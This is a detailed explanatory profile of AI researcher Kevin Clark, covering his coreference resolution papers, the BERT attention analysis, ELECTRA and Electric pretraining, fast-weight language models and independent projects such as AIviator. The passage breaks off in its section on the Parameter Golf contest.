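# Kevin Clark: research career from the Stanford NLP Group to Google and independent work

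## Who is Kevin Clark, and where has Clark worked?

Kevin Clark is an AI researcher who works mainly on language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Clark earned a PhD at Stanford University under Christopher Manning, worked at Google Brain during the degree, and then spent two and a half years as a research scientist at what is now Google DeepMind. Clark left in January 2024 and has worked independently since.

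Clark's two best-known papers both came out of the PhD years. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), written with Urvashi Khandelwal, Omer Levy and Manning, examines which words Google's language model BERT connects with each other. *ELECTRA* (2020), written with Thang Luong, Quoc Le and Manning, presents a way to train models like BERT with less computing power.

### How BERT works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers adjust to reflect how the word is used in the sentence. BERT and most later language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention to mix information from other tokens' lists into each token's list. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head gives every token in the passage a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and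 blends the tokens' information in those proportions.

In the sentence "John visited Madagascar yesterday", one attention head might put most of the weight for "visited" on "Madagascar", which adds information about the place to the numbers that represent the verb. Another head might link "visited" to "John". Any such roles develop during training without anyone assigning them, so researchers have to study a trained model to find out what its heads do.

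Google released BERT in 2018. The smaller version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. Its main training task, masked language modeling, hides 15% of the tokens in a passage and has the model predict them. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides, training hides "Madagascar" and rewards the model for giving that word a high probability. Other language models usually learn by predicting the next word, but that wouldn't work for BERT because it uses the text on both sides of each token, so the next word would already be in its input. BERT was also trained to predict whether one chunk of text really followed another, which was true half the time.

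Neither task needs a person to label anything, so almost any text will do. This kind of training, done on unlabeled text before the model has a specific task, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage, using far fewer examples. Pretraining takes most of the computing power, and much of Clark's PhD went into reducing the amount it needs.

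### Degrees and jobs

The dates below are from Clark's CV, in a copy stored in August 2026.

| Dates | Place and role | Work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 – June 2013 | University of Washington, undergraduate | Degree in computer science and mathematics |
| June – August 2011 | Facebook, intern | Models to identify apps that spread spam |
| August 2013 – May 2014 | Sift Science, intern | Fraud detection |
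| September 2014 – 2021 | Stanford, PhD student | Language processing |
| June 2017 – December 2020 | Google Brain, student researcher | Cheaper training of language models |
| August 2021 – January 2024 | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Image generators, medical question answering, language models for long texts |
| February 2024 onward | Independent | Model-training contests, a game-playing agent |

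Clark's CV has two different end dates for the PhD, March 2021 and June 2021. Stanford's library record for the thesis, *Efficient and scalable transfer learning for natural language processing* (Clark, 2021), has only the year.

Clark's Google DeepMind entry uses that name for the whole period, although no lab of that name existed in August 2021. Google had two large AI labs at the time, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, and merged them in April 2023. Using the new name for earlier years is common. When the researcher Barret Zoph, a Google Brain veteran, rejoined Google in 2026, The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* described it as a return to the organization Zoph had worked in "before it was DeepMind at all."

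Clark spent three and a half years at Stanford and Google simultaneously, advised by Manning at Stanford and Quoc Le at Google. Le also sat on Clark's Stanford thesis committee, with the linguist Dan Jurafsky, and Manning co-authored the papers that Clark wrote with Le. Le has since left Google too. Fortune (2026) reported that he left in August 2026 with the lab's chief scientist Jeff Dean and others to launch a startup, Discovery Loop.

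Clark's CV lists no employer after January 2024, and its current entry is a career break with "independent projects." Some of these were entries in public competitions. Clark improved on the best existing results in Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest to train language models under a size limit, and in the NanoGPT slowrun, which limits training data. Clark also placed fourth of 1,309 in a Kaggle contest on generating drawings from text prompts and, in 2024, first of 1,211 in RoboRumble, a league for programs that control simulated battle tanks.

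Clark was a finalist for Facebook's PhD fellowship in 2016 and won a Google PhD Fellowship in 2017. The study of BERT's attention won the best paper award at BlackboxNLP, a 2019 workshop on interpreting neural networks. In 2021 and 2023, Clark oversaw the review of submissions as an area chair at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in language processing.

### Collaborators

Manning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers listed on Clark's homepage. Clark and Manning began with coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, and wrote three papers on it in 2015 and 2016. Khandelwal and Levy worked with them on the study of BERT's attention and on a broader 2020 article about the grammatical structure that neural networks learn without instruction.

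Clark worked with Luong and Le on a different line of research. Between 2018 and 2020, the three wrote four papers with Manning on making training more effective. The first two were about learning from unlabeled text or from other models, the third was about ELECTRA, and the fourth was about a variant of it. Khandelwal also co-authored one of them.

In 2016, Clark published two papers with Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist who studies large social data sets. One was about crisis counseling, and the other presented a method for building lists of positive and negative words suited to a particular community or period.

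After the PhD, almost all of Clark's co-authors were new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was one of five co-authors on a 2022 paper about language models that keep adjusting some of their weights while they process a text. Clark and Priyank Jaini worked on two papers testing whether image generators can also recognize what is in a picture. Robert Geirhos also worked on the second. Clark worked with Paul Vicol, Kevin Swersky and David Fleet on tuning image generators toward a chosen goal, in a paper presented in 2024 that is among the latest on the list. Clark's contest entries and code since then have not led to a listed publication.

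Clark's homepage is a better guide to Clark's publications than automated databases are. The dblp bibliography lists the paper with Hinton next to one that is not on the homepage, about virtual reality tests of how pedestrians interact with self-driving vehicles. A citation total from a database that merges namesakes like this would credit Clark with other people's work.

### Counseling, medicine and a board game

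One of three projects outside Clark's main research is a counseling study that used thousands of conversations from Crisis Text Line, a service through which people in distress exchange text messages with counselors. Clark, Tim Althoff and Leskovec analyzed their language to find which strategies were associated with good outcomes. On the CV, Clark describes the aim as identifying "the most effective counseling strategies," which is a little strong. Counselors chose their own strategies, so a strategy may look good partly because skilled counselors favor it or because it suits easier conversations. Researchers can still use such a study to compare far more conversations than a supervisor could read and to find strategies to test.

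Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for answering medical questions, was a much larger effort. Clark worked on generating data for it and on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and is seventh of the paper's 31 authors. In their abstract, Karan Singhal and the other authors describe its predecessor, Med-PaLM, as the first language model to exceed a passing score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on a set of these questions, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. On the CV, Clark mistakenly lists Med-PaLM 2 as the first to pass. The team posted a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published the article in January 2025, but Clark incorrectly dates the journal article to 2023.

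Clark built AIviator alone. It plays Sky Team, a cooperative board game in which two players land an airliner by placing dice on a control panel. Clark published the code for *AIviator* on GitHub, under the account name clarkkev, with notes on how it works. The agent learned by reinforcement learning. It played many games, and training made the choices that led to better results more likely.

The network is a small transformer that takes the game state as 21 tokens. One token describes the general situation, and the other 20 cover five possible values for each of up to four dice. Each die has five possible values because the player can spend "coffee" to shift it by up to two points in either direction. For each die token, the network produces a score for every slot where the die could go and another for rerolling it. It then converts all the scores into a probability for every possible move.

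Clark used a standard learning algorithm and had more trouble generating enough games to train on. Simulating the board game became the bottleneck on a graphics processor, though Clark had assumed it would take almost no computing compared with running the network. The usual remedy is to run games on many ordinary processors and send the results over for training. Clark instead wrote the rules in JAX, a numerical computing library, so that the graphics processor could run games in large batches. The simulation then took less than 5% of the computing.

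AIviator won between 84.8% and 99.2% of its games, depending on the airport and the two players' special abilities. These are good scores, but the agent does not play under the game's time limit, and Clark gives no measured win rate for human players. The most useful ability lets the players swap dice. AIviator used it in about half of the rounds, often to hand over a die that the partner needed to keep the plane level. Clark notes that the players, who cannot talk, could in principle learn to signal through where they put their dice, but does not report testing whether they did.

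### Teaching and public statements

At Stanford, Clark was head teaching assistant for CS224N, the university's course on language processing with deep learning. Clark coordinated the other assistants for a class of more than 500 students, wrote course material, mentored over 20 project groups and gave three lectures. In 2018, a course at the University of Pisa referred students to a presentation by Clark for its session on semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled data.

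In these records, Clark comes closest to a public statement about where AI was going in one of Clark's Stanford lectures. Stanford's course schedule lists a session on the future of the field on March 14, 2019, without naming the lecturer. Clark's matching slides, *The Future of Deep Learning + NLP*, are mostly an argument about data. Deep learning had done best where examples were plentiful, as in image recognition, where the ImageNet collection had 14 million pictures. Most language tasks had 100,000 labeled examples or fewer, even in English, and other languages had less. Clark presented unlabeled text as an increasingly popular solution.

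The main example was back-translation. To train an English-to-French system, researchers take ordinary French sentences and have a second system translate them into English. They then train the first system to recover the original French, so it learns to produce real French even when the English is clumsy. Clark cited an English–German system that used 226 million single-language sentences on top of 4.5 million translated pairs. It scored 35.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 29.1 for the best earlier system on the slide.

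Clark described the limits of translation systems that learn without translated pairs. They had worked reasonably well between English and French, which are fairly similar, but one such system scored 4.5 between English and Turkish, where ordinary supervised training scored about 20. Later in the lecture, Clark discussed scale and GPT-2, OpenAI's then new language model. Clark compared its 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, with the roughly one billion synapses in a honey bee's brain.

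The outline also listed a part on "Risks and social impact of NLP technology," but the reposted copy of the slides ends before it, at GPT-2's results. A set of notes on the session, *Future of NLP + Deep Learning*, lists only bias in decision making under social impact, and includes interpretability and healthcare among the future directions. The notes do not name the lecturer or record an opinion on any of these subjects. The course had already covered risk two days earlier, in Margaret Mitchell's guest lecture on safety, bias and fairness.

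The lecture outline is too little evidence to attribute a position on AI risk to Clark. A lecturer can include a topic because students ought to hear about it, and Clark's CV, which runs to the present, contains no comment on AI risk. The study of BERT's attention is interpretability research because it examines what goes on inside a model, but that doesn't show Clark took it up out of concern about safety. Stanford's schedule links to official slides and a video of the 2019 session, where readers could check what Clark told the class.

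## What did Clark find about how neural networks handle reference and grammar?

Clark's work on this question began with coreference resolution. A coreference system has to find the referring expressions in a text, called mentions, and sort them into clusters, one for each person or thing. In the sentence "Bill Clinton applauded when Clinton finished her speech," a reader can tell from "her" that the second "Clinton" isn't Bill. The system should therefore put "Bill Clinton" in one cluster and "Clinton" and "her" in another.

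Many of the best systems in the mid-2010s used mention ranking, which compares mentions two at a time. It scores every earlier mention as a possible match for the current one, then links the current mention to the best match, or to none if nothing fits. In the example, the system can easily make a mistake by linking "Clinton" to "Bill Clinton" and "her" to "Clinton", since each pair looks like a good match. This puts all three in one cluster, even if the system scored "her" and "Bill Clinton" as a terrible match.

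### From pairs to clusters

Clark and Manning addressed this by comparing whole clusters. Their 2015 system did this with hand-designed features. In *Improving Coreference Resolution by Learning Entity-Level Distributed Representations* (2016), they had a neural network learn the comparison.

The network first represents each pair of mentions as 500 numbers, based on the words in and around both mentions and a few other clues, such as how far apart the mentions are and whether they share a word. To compare two clusters, the network takes every pair with one mention from each cluster and keeps the highest and the average value at each of the 500 positions. A final layer turns these values into a score for merging the clusters. In the example, the bad match between "her" and "Bill Clinton" now counts against putting the two Clintons together.

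One wrong merger can lead to others, so Clark and Manning had the system make the easiest decisions first and let it make mistakes during training so it would learn to cope with them. At each step, the training program tried every available merger, completed the document with near-ideal choices based on the correct answers, and scored the result. The network learned to favor mergers that led to good final clusters. These refinements added only about 0.15 and 0.3 points in English. Starting from the weights of a trained mention-ranking network helped far more, and the score fell by five points without it.

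### Training for the final score

Later that year, Clark and Manning went back to mention ranking and changed the training instead. Until then they had used a fixed penalty for each kind of mistake, which they chose by training many versions of the system. For English, the penalties were 1.0 for linking to the wrong mention, 0.8 for missing a link and 0.4 for linking a mention that should have had no link. But mistakes of the same kind can do very different amounts of damage. Wrongly joining two clusters of ten mentions is much worse than joining two single mentions.

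In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (2016), Clark and Manning calculated separately how much each decision hurt the result. Their reward function was B³, a standard measure of how well each mention's cluster matches the correct one. A mention-ranking system makes each link independently, so a program can change one link, keep all the others and calculate B³ again. The penalty for a link is the difference between its B³ score and the score the best alternative would have given. They called this reward rescaling. They also tried REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

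They tested all these systems on CoNLL 2012, a shared set of documents in which people have marked the coreference. The score is an average of B³ and two other measures, out of 100.

| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system by other researchers | 64.21 | 60.06 |
| First 2016 paper, mention ranking | 64.76 | 63.09 |
| First 2016 paper, cluster ranking | 65.29 | 63.66 |
| Second 2016 paper, fixed penalties | 65.36 | 63.54 |
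| Second 2016 paper, REINFORCE | 65.41 | 63.64 |
| Second 2016 paper, reward rescaling | 65.73 | 63.88 |

Comparing clusters added only about half a point in each language, a gain Clark and Manning acknowledged was "fairly modest" for a much more complicated model. The neural network improved more clearly on their 2015 system in linking phrases with different main words, such as "the gun" and "the rifle". On a measure that combines wrong and missed links, it scored 18.9 for these pairs, compared with 10.7 for the older system. But such pairs make up only about 1.2% of the links in the test, so getting more of them right hardly affected the overall score.

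Reward rescaling gave the best results, although part of its lead over cluster ranking came from longer training and better mention detection. With those improvements but the old fixed penalties, mention ranking matched cluster ranking in English. Reward rescaling added 0.37 points in English and 0.34 in Chinese.

The system trained with reward rescaling made slightly more errors in English, 4,966 against 4,933, but they were less damaging. For example, it missed fewer links for proper names, which often connect distant parts of a document. It made more minor errors, such as linking a name that should have stood alone. On average, the calculated penalties were very close to the fixed ones that Clark and Manning had found by trial and error, but they varied widely from case to case.

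*Optimizing Differentiable Relaxations of Coreference Evaluation Metrics* (2017) pursued the same goal by approximating the evaluation metrics with smooth functions that ordinary training can optimize. It cited Clark and Manning when describing mention ranking as the framework behind the best systems of the time.

### What BERT's attention heads do

Unlike these coreference systems, which learned from documents with the answers marked, BERT learned from unlabeled text. It still did very well on many language tasks after fine-tuning. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues investigated how much grammar and coreference it had learned from that text.

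They ran the smaller BERT on 1,000 random passages from Wikipedia, each with two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, and recorded the weights from all 144 attention heads. A head calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

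The head then blends the tokens' values in these proportions.

Some attention heads follow simple patterns. Four put an average of more than half their weight on the previous token, and five do the same with the next token. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, and their output is roughly a blend of the whole passage. Heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, which surprised Clark and colleagues because other researchers had improved translation models by training heads to differ.

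### The separator token

BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received over half of the attention, although they carry no meaning of their own. If an attention head spread its weight evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators together would get less than 2%.

Clark and colleagues suspected that a head puts its weight on a separator when the head's function doesn't apply to a word. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs. Words other than nouns are rarely direct objects, and in this head they put most of their weight on the separator. Clark and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the separators' own attention went to the separators themselves. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that separators gather a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because their attention should then range over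 the whole passage.

To test the idea, they calculated how much a tiny change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the exact amount of attention to separators doesn't matter much. BERT might still need the separators, though, since removing them would shift a large amount of weight to other tokens.

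Researchers have since found similar behavior in much larger language models, where the first token often receives most of the weight. They call such tokens attention sinks. The formula above helps explain them, because it requires a head's weights to add up to one. The head therefore can't switch off, but it can come close by putting its weight on a token whose value is near zero. If a program drops the first tokens of a long text to save memory, a model's predictions can get much worse, because the weight then has to go to tokens that carry content.

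### Grammar and coreference in single heads

Clark and colleagues next tested the heads, without further training, on *Wall Street Journal* articles in which people had marked the grammatical links between words. For each word, they took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

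| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | "the", "cat" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | "visited", "Madagascar" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | "was", "built" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and object | "in", "Madagascar" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | "John", "visited" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "board", "game" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
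| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

No head was good at grammar in general, but some were very good at one relation. The 86.8% accuracy on direct objects is impressive because a direct object can be several words away from its verb. Picking the best of 144 heads after seeing the results inflates the figures somewhat, but luck can't explain a lead of more than 40 points. The best head for nouns that modify nouns, however, did no better than always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues noted that they had highlighted the relations heads did best on, and said they would not claim that single heads capture grammatical structure as a whole.

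The best heads in Clark's tests were all in layers 4 to 9 of BERT's 12. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) also found that attention matched grammatical links most strongly in the middle layers of the smallest version of GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word. *Open Sesame* (2019) reported that BERT's attention tends to favor the correct noun phrase when a verb has to agree with its subject or a pronoun refers back to something, but that this preference is a matter of degree, even where grammar makes a sharp distinction. Later experiments showed that heads that focus on grammatically related words appear abruptly, at a consistent point in the training of models like BERT.

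One head in layer 5 was fairly good at coreference. It picked out a correct earlier mention 65% of the time on CoNLL 2012 documents, which Clark and colleagues cut to 128 tokens. Choosing the nearest mention worked 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word worked 52%, and a short set of hand-written rules reached 69%. A neural system trained for the task had scored 83%, though on full documents and with a different way of finding mentions. The head did especially well on descriptive phrases such as "the company", perhaps because it can match synonyms.

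### Combining all the heads

If each head covers only one or two relations, BERT's knowledge of grammar may be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues measured this with a probe, a small model they trained on labeled sentences to predict from BERT's attention which other word each word grammatically depends on. They left BERT itself unchanged.

The simplest version gives each head a fixed importance and adds up their weights. It found 61% of the links. A better version, which found 77%, also uses standard lists of numbers that represent word meanings, so it can rely on different heads for different words. For "the" and "cat", for example, it can rely mostly on the head that connects articles to nouns.

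A probe may get a high score by learning grammar during its own training, so its score has to be compared with others. A small network given the same word information and the distances between words, but no attention, scored 58%. A probe that used attention from a mostly untrained BERT scored only 30%. These results are strong evidence that BERT's training put a lot of grammatical information into its attention.

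They don't show how much BERT uses that information. Later comparisons of language models found that a probe's accuracy in recovering grammatical structure is a poor guide to how well a model does on tests of grammar. Some of these tests check whether the model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one.

### Does attention explain what a model does?

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had already questioned the use of attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often disagree with other measures of which words matter to a model's output. They could also often change the weights substantially without changing the output.

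Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it gave a particular answer. If a head has learned to find direct objects, that is worth knowing even if BERT doesn't always use the head in a given task.

This is a reasonable defense of the study, but it limits what the results can show. Clark's own work on separators supports Jain and Wallace's main point, because the tokens that got the most attention in the middle layers had very little influence on the output. To show that BERT relies on its direct-object head, researchers would have to disable the head and see whether BERT gets worse at sentences where direct objects matter. Clark and colleagues didn't do this, but they cited studies in which researchers removed many heads, including some from BERT, without much harm. In translation models, the important heads that remained tended to have recognizable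 roles.

### The 2020 article with Manning

Clark and his colleagues from the attention study then joined John Hewitt, another Stanford researcher, to write a broader article for the journal PNAS. *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020) combined the work on attention with Hewitt's research on the numbers BERT uses to represent words. Self-supervision means that the training task comes from the text itself.

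In a sentence like "The chef who ran to the store was out of food," the words "store" and "was" are next to each other, but the chef is the one who was out of food. Linguists can represent the sentence's grammar with a tree that connects each word to the one it depends on. In the tree, "was" is closer to "chef" than to "store".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's internal numbers contain such trees. If *h* stands for a word's list of numbers, they looked for one matrix *B* that would make this squared distance match the number of steps between two words in the tree:

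$$d(i,j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

They used the same matrix for every sentence, and connecting the words that are closest by this measure recovered much of the tree. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) addressed why the distance has to be squared. If each connection in a tree is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them.

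Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered about 80% of the connections, but it didn't have to identify which word depended on which. Clark and colleagues thought their 77% was close enough to suggest that BERT's attention contains most of the grammatical information in its word representations. The comparison is only rough because the two tests differ in several ways.

In the PNAS article, Manning and colleagues used these results to challenge a common view in linguistics that language models have no scientific interest. They acknowledged that a system trained to predict words might have learned only which words tend to occur together, but BERT had learned much of the structure that linguists describe, without seeing any labeled trees. Manning told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that this was "nothing short of miraculous." Clark's 2019 study covered only English,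 but Manning also described work led by the Stanford student Ethan Chi, which found evidence that BERT learns some grammatical patterns shared by languages as different as English, French and Chinese.

The results show that a network can learn a lot of grammar from text alone, but they are weaker evidence about how children learn it, because BERT trained on 3.3 billion tokens, far more language than a child hears. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, note that transformers have no direct built-in preference for tree structures, and suggest that adding one could help them learn from less data. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it is still unknown whether modern language models learn these different kinds of structure by a common principle,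 partly because researchers have seldom tracked how they develop during training.

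## How did Clark make language models cheaper to train?

Clark made language models cheaper to train mainly by having them learn more from each passage of text. This approach led to ELECTRA in 2020, after two papers on making better use of limited training data.

The first, *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training* (2018), combines labeled examples with unlabeled text. The model's main predictor uses the whole sentence, while several auxiliary predictors use only part of it, such as the words to the left of the one being labeled. On unlabeled sentences, the auxiliary predictors are trained to match the main predictor's output. Because they have less information, this requires better representations of the words. The main predictor uses the same representations, so it improves too. The finished model doesn't need the auxiliary predictors, so they don't make it larger or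 slower.

*BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) uses distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. Clark and his coauthors trained a separate model for each of several language tasks, then trained a single model to reproduce the predictions of all of them. During that training, they gradually replaced the predictions with the correct answers so that the single model could outperform the separate ones.

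### How ELECTRA works

BERT processes every token in a passage but learns only from the 15% that training hides. During training, a mask symbol also replaces most of the hidden tokens, and this symbol never appears in the text BERT processes later. Clark, Luong, Le and Manning addressed both problems with ELECTRA, a model trained by replaced token detection. It reads a passage in which some tokens are substitutes and predicts whether each token is the original.

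A second, smaller network called the generator supplies the substitutes. It is a masked language model like BERT. If training hides "landed" and the second "the" in "The pilot landed the plane on the runway," the generator might fill the gaps with "parked" and "the", which gives "The pilot parked the plane on the runway."

The discriminator, which is the actual ELECTRA model, should label "parked" as a substitute and the other seven words as original, including the second "the", which the generator happened to get right. The new sentence is grammatical, so the discriminator can only spot the substitute if it has learned something about what pilots do on runways. ELECTRA learns from all eight words here, while BERT would learn from only two.

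The two networks train together on a combined loss, which measures their errors:

$$\min_{\theta_G,\,\theta_D} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x, \theta_G) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}}(x, \theta_D)$$

Here *x* is a passage, and the two θs are the weights of the generator and the discriminator. The generator's loss is the usual one for masked language modeling, and it is high when the generator gives the hidden tokens a low probability. If *D(t)* is the discriminator's probability that token *t* is original, its loss is:

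$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disc}} = -\sum_{t\ \text{original}} \log D(t) \;-\; \sum_{t\ \text{replaced}} \log\bigl(1 - D(t)\bigr)$$

The team multiplied the discriminator's loss by a weight, λ, of 50, because its yes-or-no predictions produce much smaller losses than the generator's choice among 30,000 tokens. After pretraining, they threw the generator away and fine-tuned only the discriminator.

ELECTRA resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to fool a discriminator, but ELECTRA's generator is trained only to predict the hidden tokens. In a GAN that makes images, the training signal can pass from the discriminator back through the image to the generator. With text, the signal is blocked because picking a word is a discrete choice.

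The team tried to get around the problem with reinforcement learning. The generator trained this way predicted 58% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 65% with ordinary training. Its substitutes also had little variety because it put most of its probability on a single token. ELECTRA still beat BERT with this method but did worse than the standard version.

ELECTRA worked best with a generator a quarter to half the size of the discriminator, perhaps because a larger generator produces better substitutes and makes the discriminator's task too hard. A small generator also reduces computing, since one as large as the discriminator would roughly double the computing needed for each training step.

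### How much computing ELECTRA saved

The team tested ELECTRA on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. In the table, RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook researchers trained for longer on more text, and GPT is OpenAI's first model of that name.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining computing (10¹⁸ operations) | GLUE score |
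|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small | 14 million | 1.4 | 75.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 1.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT | 117 million | 40 | 78.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 64 | 82.2 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 110 million | 64 | 85.1 |
| BERT-Large, trained by Clark's team | 335 million | 710 | 87.2 |
| ELECTRA-Large, shorter run | 335 million | 710 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 3,200 | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large, longer run | 335 million | 3,100 | 89.5 |

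ELECTRA-Small trained in four days on one graphics processor and beat GPT, which had used almost 30 times as much computation. With equal computation, ELECTRA beat BERT by 4.8 points for small models, 2.9 for medium models and 1.8 for large models.

Clark reports a fivefold efficiency gain on his CV, which is a fair description of the large models. RoBERTa used 4.5 times as much computing as the shorter ELECTRA run for about the same score, and XLNet, another model, used 5.4 times as much. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because other teams trained those models and RoBERTa's data was somewhat different. The gain was larger for small models. ELECTRA-Small was an eighth of the way through its training, at 12 hours, when it overtook the fully trained BERT-Small.

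To find out where the gain came from, Clark and Manning's team trained three models that were partway between BERT and ELECTRA.

| Training task | Mask symbol | Tokens it learns from | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | 15% | 82.2 |
| Predict the original token, with substitutes instead of mask symbols | No | 15% | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA, judging only the hidden positions | No | 15% | 82.4 |
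| Predict the original token at every position | No | All | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | No | All | 85.0 |

Removing the mask symbol added only 0.2 points. Learning from every token instead of 15% of them added 1.9 points when the model predicted the original tokens and 2.6 when it detected substitutes. With only 15% of the tokens, detecting substitutes was no better than predicting the original tokens, so most of ELECTRA's advantage came from learning from every token.

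ELECTRA still led by 0.7 points when both methods used every token. The team suspected that it uses its parameters more efficiently because it doesn't have to work out the probability of every word that could fit, but said this needed more analysis. Small ELECTRA models also outperformed BERT when both were trained until they stopped improving, so the method does more than speed up learning.

### Electric and later models

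Later in 2020, the same four researchers published *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models* (2020), which presents a variant called Electric. A cloze task is a fill-in-the-blank exercise, like BERT's. Electric gives each token a number called its energy, which is low if the token fits the words around it. In principle, this formula turns the energy into a probability:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(-E(x)_t)}{Z_t}$$

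Calculating *Z* exactly would mean trying every word in the vocabulary at that position. Electric avoids this with noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns to distinguish real data from fake data drawn from a known distribution. According to *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), the fake tokens come from a pair of transformers, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so Electric needs no mask symbols.

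Electric's training is therefore very similar to ELECTRA's, although Clark and the other researchers derived it entirely from the fill-in-the-blank task. They concluded that ELECTRA learns the same task as BERT through "negative sampling", comparing the right answer with a few wrong ones instead of the whole vocabulary. Electric can also score every token in a sentence in one pass, while BERT has to hide each token in turn.

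Microsoft researchers adopted replaced token detection in 2021 for DeBERTaV3. ELECTRA's two networks share the numbers that represent each token, and the researchers found that the two training tasks change these numbers in conflicting ways. They fixed this by stopping the discriminator's training from changing the generator's copy. DeBERTaV3 beat ELECTRA on GLUE and was hard to surpass for years.

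ModernBERT, released in December 2024, was trained with masked language modeling rather than the replaced token detection used for DeBERTaV3, and its base version narrowly beat DeBERTaV3's on GLUE. In 2025, Wissam Antoun, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah trained ModernBERT on the same French text as a model built like DeBERTaV3. The older design scored better and learned more from the same amount of data, but ModernBERT was faster. This is encouraging for replaced token detection, but the models also differ in architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the training task contributed.

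### Models that learn while they read

Clark's 2022 paper with Hinton is about the computing needed for dynamic evaluation, which improves a language model's predictions by continuing to train it on the text it is processing. After each chunk, the program adjusts the weights to make that chunk more predictable, which usually helps with the next one too. This takes more than three times as much computing as processing the text without updating the weights.

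In *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (2022), Clark, Guu and colleagues reduced the computation needed to adjust a language model's weights as it reads. They added a small layer of "fast weights" on top of the transformer and adjusted only that layer. Training also includes these adjustments, so the model learns to use them well.

The team saved more computing by never building the adjusted weights. Suppose the layer multiplies an input *v* by a weight matrix *W*. Its output at position *t* is then:

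$$o'_t = v'_t W - \alpha \sum_{i<t} (v'_t \cdot v_i)\, g_i$$

The first part is the normal output. In the second part, *g* is the gradient, the direction in which changing an earlier output would have increased the error. Subtracting it moves the current output in a direction that would have reduced that earlier error. The correction is larger if the earlier input was similar to the current one. α is a learned step size. This is a form of attention, so the program can calculate it for all positions in parallel.

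On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, fast weights reduced the perplexity of the Transformer-XL model from 18.1 to 16.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Dynamic evaluation reached 16.4 but processed only 510 tokens per second, compared with 1,340 for fast weights and 1,575 for the unmodified model. Fast weights helped most with rare words, long documents and words that had already appeared, but made predictions slightly worse for a word's first appearance.

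Clark and colleagues tested models with up to 257 million parameters. Early experiments suggested that the benefit shrinks in larger models, and they thought such a layer was unlikely to help much in a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

### Parameter Golf

In 2026, Clark entered OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, in which each model and its training code had to fit in a total of 16 MB. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The score was the average number of bits needed to store each byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244 bits per byte.

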